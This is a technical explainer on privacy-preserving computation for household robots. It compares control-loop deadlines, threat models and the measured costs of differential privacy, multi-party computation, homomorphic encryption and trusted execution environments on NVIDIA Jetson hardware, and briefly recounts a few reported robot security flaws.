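# Privacy-preserving computation on robots: what each technique costs and where it can run

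## What does a robot compute, and how quickly must the answer arrive?

Privacy-preserving computation is a group of techniques that keep data secret while a computer works on it. Ordinary encryption protects a photograph stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a program looking for a cup in the photograph must normally decrypt it first, and then anyone who controls the computer can see it. This is a practical concern for a household robot, which carries cameras and microphones through bedrooms, keeps a map of the rooms, and runs neural networks that its maker paid to train and does not want competitors to copy.

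The robot also moves, so delays from these techniques matter more here than in an office. If an answer reaches the control loop late, the robot can drop a plate or tip over. The delay a robot can tolerate varies by a factor of more than 10,000 from one part of its software to another.

### From camera image to motor

NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for housework, has four microphones and two 8.85-megapixel cameras, according to 1X's *NEO* page. The cameras run at 90 frames a second and together produce about 1.6 billion pixels every second. Many other robot cameras run at about 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds (ms) to process each image before the next one arrives.

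*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that use large pretrained models, divides the software that handles such an image into modules. Perception turns raw pixels into observations, such as a list of objects and their locations. Planning breaks an instruction such as "load the dishwasher" into steps, and the policy chooses the next action for the current step. Kinematics control converts that action into joint movements the arm can make, and execution drives the motors. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, combines planning and policy.

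The layers run at very different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher, controlled by three stacked networks. The top one interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle one turns camera images, touch and joint readings into a target for every joint, 200 times a second. The bottom one, a small network of 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. In the original Helix of 2025, the top network ran at about 7 to 9 Hz, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. Joint and motor control can run faster still. *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing* (2019), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, gives rates of 0.5 to 10 kHz for joint control and 20 to 100 kHz for motor control, on a chip inside the robot.

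Planning in words is at the slow end of the range. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives speeds for the robot computer that NEO carries. On that computer, Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, produces a total of 79 tokens (word fragments) a second across up to eight simultaneous requests. A 200-token plan therefore takes at least 2.5 seconds, or nearly 16 with the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

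VLAs fall in between. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs on the same type of computer and found that one call takes from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds before optimisation. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoids, takes 119 ms.

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, slightly above NEO's walking speed of 1.4, travels 15 cm during a 100 ms delay. The table shows the same calculation for each layer.

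| Part of the software | Example rate | Time for one cycle | Distance covered at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written task plan of 200 tokens | Every few seconds | 2.5 s or more | 3.75 m or more |
| One VLA call (GR00T N1.7, unoptimised) | Up to 8 a second | 119 ms | 18 cm |
| Camera image | 30 a second | 33 ms | 5 cm |
| Joint targets (Helix 02) | 200 a second | 5 ms | 7.5 mm |
| Balance and contact (Helix 02) | 1,000 a second | 1 ms | 1.5 mm |
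| Motor drive | 20,000 to 100,000 a second | 0.01 to 0.05 ms | Under 0.1 mm |

A single network can run at two of these rates. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) presents a model for drones that produces one steering action in 51 ms but needs 154 to 165 ms when it also describes the scene in two or three sentences. The description runs as a background job because otherwise the drone would steer only about six times a second.

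### Deadlines, jitter and the worst case

A controller's sampling period is the time from one reading and command to the next, which is 1 ms for a loop that runs 1,000 times a second. The deadline is the latest a result can arrive and still be useful to the loop.

Some robot makers publish the deadline. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes a research arm that receives commands from an external computer and returns measurements at 1 kHz. It specifies that the network round trip, the external computer's calculation and the arm's own processing must together take less than 1 ms. If a cycle takes longer, the arm discards the command, and it stops after 20 lost commands in a row, which takes 20 ms.

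Average running time is a poor guide to whether a program will meet such a deadline, because of jitter, the variation in how long the same computation takes from one run to the next. In an example from Franka Robotics, 10,000 test packets took an average of 0.240 ms to reach the arm and return, but the slowest took 0.502 ms. In a 1 ms cycle, that leaves 0.76 ms for everything else on average, but only 0.50 ms in the slowest case. Other cycles could be slower still, since the test covered only ten seconds of operation and an hour contains 3.6 million cycles. Safety depends on the worst-case execution time, the longest the computation can take, which a test run may never reach.

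A privacy technique that adds a steady delay can therefore be easier to accept than one with a lower average delay. Encryption that adds 0.3 ms to every cycle might fit the Franka loop, but encryption that adds 0.1 ms on average and occasionally stalls for 30 ms stops the arm.

A slow job can also delay unrelated work. Many robots connect their programs with ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), software that passes messages between them and decides which function runs next. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the default scheduler in the releases from 2020 to 2024 collects the functions that are ready, with at most one pending run of each, executes them one after another without interruption, and only then checks for new work. Suppose a function that encrypts a camera image takes 100 ms and shares a thread with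 a control function due every 10 ms. Ten control updates fall due while the encryption runs, but the scheduler executes only one afterwards. Giving the timers a separate thread eases the problem, though Casini and colleagues caution that complex systems cannot always spare one.

### Why action chunks help the large model only

A VLA that takes 100 ms to run cannot compute a new command every 20 ms. Each run therefore usually produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot carries out while the model computes the next chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) defines the delay from inference (running a trained model on new input) as d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋, where δ is the time to generate a chunk and Δt is the sampling period. This is the number of control steps that pass before the new chunk is ready. In the paper's experiments,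 a two-armed robot ran π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, with Δt = 20 ms and 50 actions per chunk, so each run supplied one second of movement. A run took 97 ms and the local network added 10 to 20 ms, so d was about 6.

The simplest way to use chunks is to execute one, stop, and wait for the next. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs, tested this with an industrial arm that picked up a cup, executing 25 actions at 20 Hz before each pause. With S actions per chunk, each lasting Δt seconds, and a round trip of L seconds, the arm executes about S/(L + SΔt) actions a second. As the round trip grew from 111 to 3,653 ms across four versions of the software, the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions a second. Because the cup stays still, delay in this set-up mostly just slows the robot.

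Black and colleagues avoid the pauses with real-time chunking, which computes the next chunk while the current one plays. It freezes the actions that the robot will have carried out by the time the new chunk arrives, then generates the rest to follow them smoothly. In tests on six tasks, from folding shirts to lighting a candle with a match, added delays of 100 and 200 ms did not reduce throughput, whereas throughput under stop-and-wait fell as the delay grew. Another method, which averages overlapping chunks, shook the arms so hard that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

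Real-time chunking can tolerate a delay of at most half a chunk, which is 25 steps or 500 ms on this robot. This limit follows from the requirement that d ≤ s ≤ H − d, where d is the delay in steps, H is the length of the chunk, and s is the number of actions the robot executes from it. The experiments tested delays only up to about 16 steps. The model and its network link already use roughly 120 ms, so any added protection must fit into the remaining 380 ms or so.

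Using all of that time would be unwise, because chunks make a robot slower to react. If something changes just after the camera image that the model used, the robot can't respond until the next image has been taken and the next chunk is ready, which can take up to (s + d)Δt. With s = 25 and d = 6, that is 620 ms, in which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 93 cm. *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work on real-time VLAs for smoothing the joins between chunks while often neglecting reaction time. Acting on an image half a second older may be harmless when the robot is stacking plates, but it could be dangerous when a toddler walks into the room.

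Chunks don't relax the motor loop's deadline. A chunk contains targets, and every millisecond the controller must still compare each target with the joint's measured position and correct the difference. These corrections can't be computed in advance because they depend on events as they happen, such as a foot slipping.

Some VLAs are too slow even when they produce actions in chunks. Xu and colleagues required 20 actions a second, and only 10 of the 19 configurations they timed on the robot computer met that rate. Model size has little to do with the result. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 have 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters, but GR00T produces 16 actions in 119 ms, while VLA-0 takes 6.3 seconds to produce eight because it generates them token by token. Specialised code for the graphics processor (GPU) and 4-bit weights cut the time for GR00T to 46 ms, and for π0.5 with shorter chunks from 318 to 44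 ms. A privacy technique that can't use such code loses this speedup of 2.6 to 7.2 times, in addition to any time its own computation takes.

### The computer and the battery

According to Maheshwari, Jetson Thor, the computer in NEO, performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB a second, and draws 40 to 130 watts. The 2,070 trillion figure is for 4-bit numbers in networks whose zeros fall in a pattern that the chip can skip. Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 8.1 trillion for 32-bit numbers. Encryption schemes typically work with long integers, so the 2,070 trillion figure can't be used to estimate how fast they run.

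Memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Reading four billion 16-bit weights once takes about 29 ms at 273 GB a second, however fast the arithmetic is, and Xu and colleagues found that such reads limit the speed of the step in which the optimised models generate their actions. Preparing the images and the instruction on the ordinary processor takes 39% of GR00T's optimised 46 ms.

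The battery also limits computing. 1X lists NEO's battery capacity as 842 watt-hours and its run-time as four hours, which means an average of about 210 watts for motors, sensors and computing together. Thor at full power would use more than 60% of that. Another 20 watts of continuous computing would shorten the run-time by about 21 minutes.

### What there is to hide

Gong and colleagues list private environments, identities, preferences and patterns of behaviour among the things a robot can expose. In a home, that includes images, sound and the map, which shows the layout of the rooms. Combined with a log of the robot's movements, the map can show when nobody is home.

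The maker has its own secrets, including the model's weights and training demonstrations. A VLA with four billion parameters has about 8 GB of weights, stored in a machine that the customer owns and can take apart. The demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing a task or steering a robot through it, are expensive; Figure used more than 1,000 hours of human motion data for its balance network alone. Demonstrations from customers' homes are private to both the customer and the maker. When NEO cannot do a chore, its owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that this employee wears a virtual-reality headset and has access to the robot's cameras.

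In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller, so he extracted the security token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that DJI's servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, giving him access to live camera feeds. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) lists microphones and home layouts as also exposed, and reports that DJI has issued a fix. Azdoufal did not need to break any encryption, because the servers were able to release the data and sent it to the wrong person.

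Robots made by the Chinese company Unitree have themselves been vulnerable to attack. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of several four-legged and humanoid models. One infected robot could then infect another. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an August 2026 entry by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, records another way into Unitree's G1 humanoid over Bluetooth, which required neither pairing nor a password. An intruder with complete control of a robot can read whatever its operating system can read.

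Researchers have proposed six techniques to limit what such an intruder, a server or another party can learn. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing its memory and code. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, producing an encrypted result. Secure multi-party computation (SMPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system releases. Federated learning (FL) trains one model across many devices, which send model updates but keep their raw data. A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) lets one party show that it carried out a computation correctly while revealing nothing else about its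 secret inputs.

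## Which technique hides what from whom, and how far apart are the costs?

The six techniques protect different things from different people, so a robot maker cannot choose on speed alone. The maker first needs a threat model, a statement of what to protect, from whom, and what that party can do. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that the right defence for a network of connected devices depends on whether the server is honest, curious about the data it handles, or controlled by an attacker.

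### Who could see the data

The maker of a household robot should not learn the owner's habits without permission, but the maker also wants to keep the model's weights from the owner.

Visitors, children and cleaners never agreed to be filmed. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) describes a video doorbell that films pedestrians and uploads the video to the vendor's cloud. The vendor passes some clips to a subcontractor, and the owner posts one to a neighbourhood group. A robot's footage of a dinner guest could be shared in the same ways.

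The maker and the cloud operator are often separate companies, since makers rent servers. Both matter because many robot models are too large to run fully on board and depend on a remote computer for inference (*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, 2026). Simpler machines also send data out. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examined a robot lawnmower that stored camera images and 456 MB of three-dimensional mapping data about the property, and sent its position to the maker's cloud every 30 seconds without encryption.

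The researchers also gained full control of the lawnmower's operating system. An intruder with that control can also copy any decryption keys held in ordinary memory. Owners can't always fix such flaws. When The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared in late August, nobody had confirmed which firmware version, if any, fixed the two flaws. The last party is other robots, which may receive maps or model updates from this one and, as the Unitree flaw of 2025 showed, may also attack it.

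The table sets out what each technique does about these parties.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Data, weights and intermediate results during a computation | The operating system of the same machine and anyone who controls it, including a cloud operator | A suitable processor and trust in its manufacturer |
| FHE | The input and the result | The remote machine that does the computing | A secret key that stays on another, trusted machine |
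| SMPC | Each party's input, such as an image or the weights | The other parties | At least two parties that do not collude, and a fast network |
| DP | How much any one record contributed | Anyone who receives the trained model or the statistics | Added noise, and enough records to absorb it |
| FL | Raw training data | The server that combines the updates, and other robots | Training on each robot, and further protection for the updates |
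| ZKP | Secret inputs to a computation | The party that checks the proof | A prover that sees those inputs and has time to make the proof |

### Where the keys and the parties must be

FHE protects an image only while the key and the computation are on different machines, so the robot keeps the key and a server does the computing. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026), the user's device keeps the secret key and runs the first layers of the network, and every outside machine handles only encrypted values.

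If the robot instead ran FHE on its own computer, this would add all of FHE's computing overhead without protecting the data from an intruder on that computer. The robot needs the key to read its own motor commands, so the key would be on the same machine as the encrypted data. The intruder could copy the key or take images from the camera before they are encrypted. Moving the key to the owner's phone wouldn't help, because the phone would then have to decrypt every motor command.

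*PRICE* (2026) has the same problem on a nearby server, which receives the image, extracts its features, encrypts them, and sends them to the cloud for the final calculation. The nearby server holds the secret key and can access all the data, so the user has to trust it. If the user can't, the paper proposes putting the key and the unencrypted work inside a TEE. The TEE then protects the image on the nearby server, and FHE protects only what goes to the cloud.

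SMPC has no single key to steal, but it needs several parties. It usually relies on secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces. In an example from the UK's data protection regulator, ICO (2023), a company splits its spending of £10,000 into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, keeps one piece, and gives the others to two partners. Anyone with all three pieces can add them up to recover the original figure. If a robot ran every party's program on its own computer, anyone who took over the robot would have all the pieces.

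The robot could contribute the image and the maker's server the weights, without either seeing the other's contribution. A maker could also split the work between two rented servers, but if the same cloud operator owns both, it can combine the pieces. The ICO warns about collusion, particularly where parties share infrastructure.

Federated learning (FL) changes only how the robots train a model. When a robot looks for a cup, it runs the finished model as it would have without FL, so if that model runs in the cloud, the image still goes there. FL doesn't fully protect the training data either, because an attacker can sometimes infer private details from the model updates. Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* that FL needs other techniques to offer a formal privacy guarantee.

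DP also concerns released data, such as a trained model. If a maker trains a model on recordings from 10,000 homes, DP can limit what someone who obtains the model learns about any one recording. This doesn't hide the robot's current camera image. A robot could add noise to that image before sending it, which is called local DP, but the ICO cautions that local DP needs far more noise in total and many more users to give useful results.

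A robot could use a zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) to prove to an outsider, such as an insurer, that its approved collision-avoidance program processed the camera images from a given afternoon, without handing over the images. The machine that makes the proof needs the images, so an intruder on that machine can see them too.

The TEE is therefore the only one of the six techniques that protects inference performed wholly on board. According to the *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024) from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, it remains secure even if an attacker has compromised the main operating system. It can also hide the maker's weights from the owner. For this protection to hold, the camera must deliver its images to the TEE without first passing them through ordinary memory, and the user must trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate the hardware. Attackers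 may still learn something from side channels, such as how long a computation takes.

TEEs, FHE and SMPC protect data during the computation, but whoever receives the result can read it. A 1X employee who guides NEO through a chore needs to see the room, so no method of secret computation can hide it from them. These techniques may protect a dinner guest from the cloud operator, but the owner can still see the footage unless the maker has programmed the robot to withhold it.

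Some leaks can be prevented without any of the six techniques. If DJI's servers only passed video from a vacuum to its owner's phone, ordinary encryption with keys held on those two devices would have prevented Azdoufal from seeing the feeds. Privacy-preserving computation becomes necessary when the server has to process the image.

### Three techniques on the same networks

Cost comparisons across these techniques are rare because, as Zaman and colleagues observe, most earlier surveys treated each one separately. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) compares three of them, DP, SMPC and FHE, on the same tasks.

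The experiments ran three small networks originally designed for images, LeNet-5, SqueezeNet and AlexNet (the largest), on time series from sensors. One dataset contained 5,000 heartbeats from a patient with heart failure, each recorded as 140 numbers, which the networks sorted into five classes. The others came from household electrical devices (96 numbers per recording) and a car subsystem (500 numbers). The hardware was modest, and some of it is used in robotics: a Jetson AGX board, a Raspberry Pi 5, a small Intel computer, and a 16-core desktop acting as the server.

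With FHE, the device kept the secret key and the server computed on encrypted inputs. With SMPC, the server held the model and split its weights and the computation among two or three parties. With DP, the researchers added noise during training, and the device then sent each heartbeat to the server in readable form.

The team recorded 500 inference times on the real machines and used them in a simulation of four servers and twelve devices, in which 30 to 70 users sent requests at once. Requests therefore queued, and the published averages include both waiting and computing time. The table separates the two for AlexNet on heartbeat data with 70 users. The SMPC figures are for three parties on a network of 500 megabits per second.

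| Average per request | DP | SMPC | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None | 0.15 s | 4.96 s |
| Inference | 0.044 s | 11.4 s | 664 s |
| Communication | Not given | 9.6 s | Not given |
| Queueing | 0.14 s | 55.6 s | 2,433 s |
| Total | 0.185 s | 76.8 s | 3,102 s |
| Energy | 0.0011 Wh | 0.50 Wh | 20.0 Wh |

Queueing makes up roughly three quarters of each total. A robot with a server to itself would avoid it, so the inference and communication rows are more relevant to a robot's deadlines. Inference took about 260 times as long with SMPC as with DP (475 times counting communication), and about 15,000 times as long with FHE. The paper's abstract gives FHE's response time as only about 1,000 times that of DP, which doesn't match the breakdown for AlexNet.

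DP added essentially no overhead at this stage, because a network trained with noise has the same size and runs the same way as one trained without it. AlexNet took 58.5 ms on the server without protection and 44 ms with DP. The difference is presumably due to different measuring conditions, since the noise can't make the network faster.

A robot executing action chunks from π0.5 has about 380 ms to spare, as calculated earlier. Three-party SMPC on AlexNet takes 55 times that long, and FHE more than 1,700 times. The closest result was LeNet-5 with two-party SMPC, which had a response time of 0.7 seconds with 30 users, including queueing. Raising the network speed from 250 to 500 megabits per second cut AlexNet's response time with two parties by about 30%.

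The energy figures are estimates from a simulation that uses each machine's power rating. For AlexNet with SMPC, they range from 0.31 watt-hours with two parties on the faster network to 0.74 with three on the slower one. FHE uses 20 watt-hours to classify a single heartbeat, so 42 classifications would empty a battery the size of NEO's. In practice, the server would use most of that energy.

### What the cheap option gives up

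Trieu and colleagues suggest FHE or SMPC where accuracy matters most, and DP where inference must use little compute. That advice treats the three as substitutes, but in the experiment DP protected the people whose records trained the model, while the server could read every new heartbeat. DP would therefore not help a robot maker hide living-room images from a cloud operator, despite its 44 ms inference time.

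SMPC left accuracy practically unchanged, and FHE came close to the accuracy of the unprotected networks when it represented their values with 6 bits. With DP, raising the noise setting from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 3 to 4% on heartbeats but by 35% on the car data. The lowest setting offered little privacy, with an epsilon above 10,000 for LeNet-5 on the car data. Apart from a very small allowance for failure, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 at an epsilon of 10. The noise setting had to rise to about 0.5 before epsilon fell below 10.

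A competitor who can send inputs to a model and see its answers can train an imitation on them. SMPC and FHE don't prevent this, because they leave the answers unchanged. Trieu and colleagues credit DP with making imitation harder, and tested this with LeNet-5 on the car data. When the attacker could query with 30% of the test set, the imitation trailed the original by 9.7 percentage points at the lowest noise level and by only 2.4 at the highest. More noise narrowed the gap, mostly by making the original worse, so by this measure DP offers the model's maker little protection. A TEE doesn't prevent imitation either if the robot's owner can record what the cameras see and how the arms respond.

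### Could FHE meet a 50-millisecond limit?

Trieu and colleagues write that optimised FHE can meet limits such as 50 ms in self-driving cars, at around 5 watts per vehicle, but their own measurements contradict this. The optimisations they name are simpler models, 4- to 6-bit numbers, and powerful servers nearby.

AlexNet takes 56 to 64 ms unprotected, which already exceeds the limit. With FHE it takes 664 seconds, more than 13,000 times the limit, even with 4-bit numbers and a server. Using 6-bit numbers would make it seven to nine times slower. Encrypting the input alone takes almost 5 seconds, and a faster server wouldn't shorten this step because it runs on the device.

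A simpler model helps, but far too little. With 30 users under FHE, LeNet-5 responded nearly 11 times faster than AlexNet and used about one eighteenth of the energy. Dividing 664 seconds by those factors gives a rough inference time of 37 to 60 seconds, still at least 700 times too long. LeNet-5 would use 1.1 watt-hours per inference, as much as a 5-watt allowance provides in 13 minutes.

*Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) is more cautious than Trieu and colleagues. It concludes that homomorphic encryption can lengthen inference by orders of magnitude, which may rule it out for autonomous vehicles and industrial control. Trieu and colleagues' measurements support that view, at least for the software they used.

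The study tested only one software library per technique. Its FHE library, Concrete-ML, handled at most 8 bits in the version used, and other FHE software may be considerably faster. But a robot's camera images could require more computation because they are much larger inputs. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, over 1,000 times as many as a heartbeat, and NEO's cameras produce far larger images. The computation wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion, but nothing in the study suggests that protecting a robot's vision would take less of it than protecting a heartbeat.

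The results are also of little use for estimating worst cases. Response times formed one cluster under DP, two under SMPC and several under FHE, but the simulated queues contribute to that spread. A robot designer would need to know how long the slowest inference takes on an otherwise idle server, which the averages don't show.

Trieu and colleagues left out FL because it concerns training, and they did not test a TEE, the one technique that could protect a robot's on-board inference. *ORQ* (2025), a paper on analysing private data, ranks TEEs as having the lowest overhead and the greatest risks of the three main approaches to secure computation, the other two being SMPC and FHE. TEEs have low overhead because the processor works on unencrypted numbers inside the protected region.

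## Can a robot run its vision model inside a trusted execution environment?

A robot can run a small vision model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but slowly. On one of NVIDIA's Jetson boards for robots, a compressed image classifier takes about a second per image inside the TEE, while camera images usually arrive every 33 ms. The TEE on these boards protects the processor and part of the memory but not the GPU, which normally does most of a vision model's arithmetic.

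### How TrustZone works

Jetson boards have Arm processors, whose usual TEE is TrustZone. Each processor core can run in the normal world, which holds Linux and the robot's ordinary programs, or in the secure world, which has a small, separate operating system. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) explain in *DarkneTZ* that every memory request carries an extra bit marking it as secure or not. The hardware blocks normal-world requests for secure memory, even those from Linux.

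On Jetson Thor and Orin, the secure operating system is OP-TEE (Open Portable Trusted Execution Environment), which is open source. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* page gives the current version as 4.6.0. The bootloader reserves a block of memory for it when the computer starts. Programs that run under OP-TEE are called trusted applications, and they provide services to client applications in the normal world. Suppose a client application wants a trusted application to classify a camera image. Following the sequence that NVIDIA documents, the call works like this:

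1. The client application puts the image in shared memory, which both worlds can read, and calls a function in OP-TEE's client library.
2. The library passes the request to a Linux driver, which passes it to Arm Trusted Firmware, the most privileged software on the processor.
3. A monitor in the firmware switches to the secure world. On Orin, the request goes straight to OP-TEE. On Thor it first goes through Hafnium, a hypervisor (software that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine).
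4. OP-TEE finds the right trusted application and gives it control.
5. The trusted application classifies the image, and the answer returns to the client by the same route.

A trusted application never starts an exchange itself, so a normal-world program has to call it for each new image.

### Why a vision model fits badly

Chip makers designed the secure world for small jobs, such as storing keys and checking fingerprints. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory. A forum post by DaneLLL (2022) in *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications* shows a setting of 16 MB for the older Jetson AGX Xavier. The default on Jetson Thor is 80 MB, according to a reply to somnus2021 in *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?*

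Even a network made for phones can exceed this. Xie, Wang and colleagues calculated that MobileNet needs 133.1 MB for its weights, its intermediate results and the secure operating system (*Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, 2024). The 8 GB of weights in a four-billion-parameter VLA would need 100 times Thor's default.

Developers can raise the secure memory limit. Xie and colleagues enlarged the secure memory on a Raspberry Pi to fit each model by changing 32 lines of OP-TEE. Inference ran 3.13 times as fast as in a TEE without the change and used about a third of the power. But Linux can't use memory reserved for the secure world, even when no trusted application is running. On Thor, reserving 8 GB for a VLA would take a sixteenth of the total memory, so memory alone doesn't rule out large models.

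Software is another obstacle. The usual machine-learning frameworks don't run under OP-TEE, which lacks most of the libraries they need, and TensorFlow alone takes up 1.2 GB. Xie and colleagues had to write their own inference library of about 2,500 lines and a math library of about 800.

The GPU is the hardest problem. TrustZone requires the system's designer to assign each accelerator, such as a GPU or neural processing unit (NPU), to one world. According to Moon and colleagues, designers usually leave accelerators in the normal world so that every program can use them. Moving one to the secure world would also require a driver there, but manufacturers usually supply closed-source drivers, and only for mainstream operating systems. Researchers have worked around this on other chips. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed a phone system that runs a language model under TrustZone and switches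 the NPU between the two worlds. A 2022 system called StrongBox did something similar with a GPU, but it required changes to the firmware monitor that keeps the worlds apart, and a mistake in that code could expose everything else in the secure world.

### What today's robot computers offer

NVIDIA sells GPUs that encrypt and isolate a model while it runs, a feature it calls confidential computing, but these GPUs are for servers. In *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, a developer asked how to turn the feature on in Jetson Thor, whose GPU belongs to the same Blackwell generation as some of the server products. The reply was that it seems to be unsupported there and is only for discrete GPUs (separate chips with their own memory).

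As of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for its confidential-container system lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition, all with AMD or Intel processors, but no Jetson. NVIDIA's small desktop computer, DGX Spark, doesn't support confidential computing either, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

IGX Thor, an industrial relative of Jetson Thor for surgical robots and humanoids, can take a discrete GPU. NVIDIA's datasheet gives two options, the RTX PRO 5000 and the Max-Q Workstation Edition of the RTX PRO 6000, but neither is on the list of supported GPUs. IGX Thor's Arm processor isn't on the list of supported processors either.

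*AgenTEE* (2026) describes Arm's newer design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), as intended for both edge devices and cloud servers. Mordaunt (2026), in *Confidential Computing on Arm*, explains that CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. One holds realms, which are virtual machines that neither Linux nor the hypervisor can read. The other holds only the monitor that enforces the separation. A table records which world owns each page of memory. Pages can change owner while the computer runs, so a realm can take on enough memory to fit a model and return it afterwards.

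The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that a CCA realm covers computation on the processor but not the memory of a discrete GPU. An extension called device assignment can connect a GPU to a realm after the GPU supplies a signed report of its state. Mordaunt describes the software for this as still under construction in July 2026, and the GPU must support a protocol called TDISP. According to the forum reply, Jetson Thor doesn't support TDISP either, though the developer who asked had mistaken it for a display feature.

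Thor doesn't appear to offer realms. Its processor cores can support them, but only if the chip sets a particular hardware signal, as a developer points out in *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU*. *How to Modify RME Register Values and the LEGACYTZEN Signal* reports that the register that indicates support read zero on a Thor board. NVIDIA is adding CCA to Vera, a processor for data centres, according to its *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum*. For now, a developer who wants to keep a whole model inside a Jetson's TEE has to run it on the ordinary processor cores.

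### A whole image classifier in the secure world

Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, ran a vision model inside a trusted execution environment on a Jetson AGX Xavier, using one of its eight cores. Their main test model was DeiT-Small, a vision transformer with about 21 million weights. A vision transformer is a network that splits an image into patches and compares them with one another. DeiT-Small sorted small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

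TEE-X makes the model faster in two ways, one of which is compression. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns. TEE-X replaces W with the product of two thinner matrices, A (n by h) and B (h by m), which changes the number of multiplications per row of input from nm to h(n + m). For a 400 by 400 matrix with h = 50, the number falls from 160,000 to 40,000.

A smaller h makes a layer faster but less accurate, so the researchers added random noise to each layer in turn and measured how much accuracy the model lost. They gave the more sensitive layers a larger h, then retrained the model with most weights stored as 4-bit numbers. Under a tight budget, this gave 96.4% accuracy, versus 93.6% when every layer had the same h. At the setting used for the main timing test, the model shrank from 82.7 to 3.5 MB, and inference needed at most 21.9 MB of secure memory.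 That would fit in Thor's default 80 MB but not in 16 MB.

The other change was to use the processor's vector instructions, which multiply four pairs of numbers at once. The table shows the effect of each change.

| DeiT-Small on Jetson AGX Xavier | Time per image | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, unmodified | 4.43 s | 97.3% |
| TEE, vector instructions only | 1.80 s | 97.3% |
| TEE, compression only | 1.77 s | 96.5% |
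| TEE, both | 1.08 s | 96.5% |
| GPU, no TEE, uncompressed | 1.02 s | 97.3% |

These times don't fully match the rest of the paper. In a comparison where the competing methods also used vector instructions, the full model takes 3.13 s in the TEE instead of 1.80 s.

The accuracy loss is larger on ImageNet, a harder task with bigger images and 1,000 classes. The same compression setting lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 75.8%, and a milder setting lowered it to 76.4%. Wilson and colleagues report no timings for ImageNet, and they did not test tasks closer to a robot's, such as finding the edges of a cup or estimating how far away it is.

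### What "on par with the GPU" means for a robot

Wilson and colleagues describe 1.08 s as on par with the GPU, but the GPU ran the uncompressed model and would presumably run the compressed one faster. The GPU time is also surprisingly long. On Jetson Thor, a much newer board, GR00T N1.7 takes 119 ms before optimisation, although it has about 150 times as many weights as DeiT-Small.

Moon and colleagues' measurements give a better idea of normal speed. On a Rockchip RK3588S, an Arm chip with an NPU, they ran InceptionV3, an older vision network about as large as DeiT-Small, on 224 by 224 pixel images. Without protection, it took no more than about 12 ms. The chip and the type of network are both different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a Jetson's accelerator should need tens of milliseconds at most. Wilson and colleagues don't explain why theirs took a second, but unoptimised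 GPU code is one possible cause.

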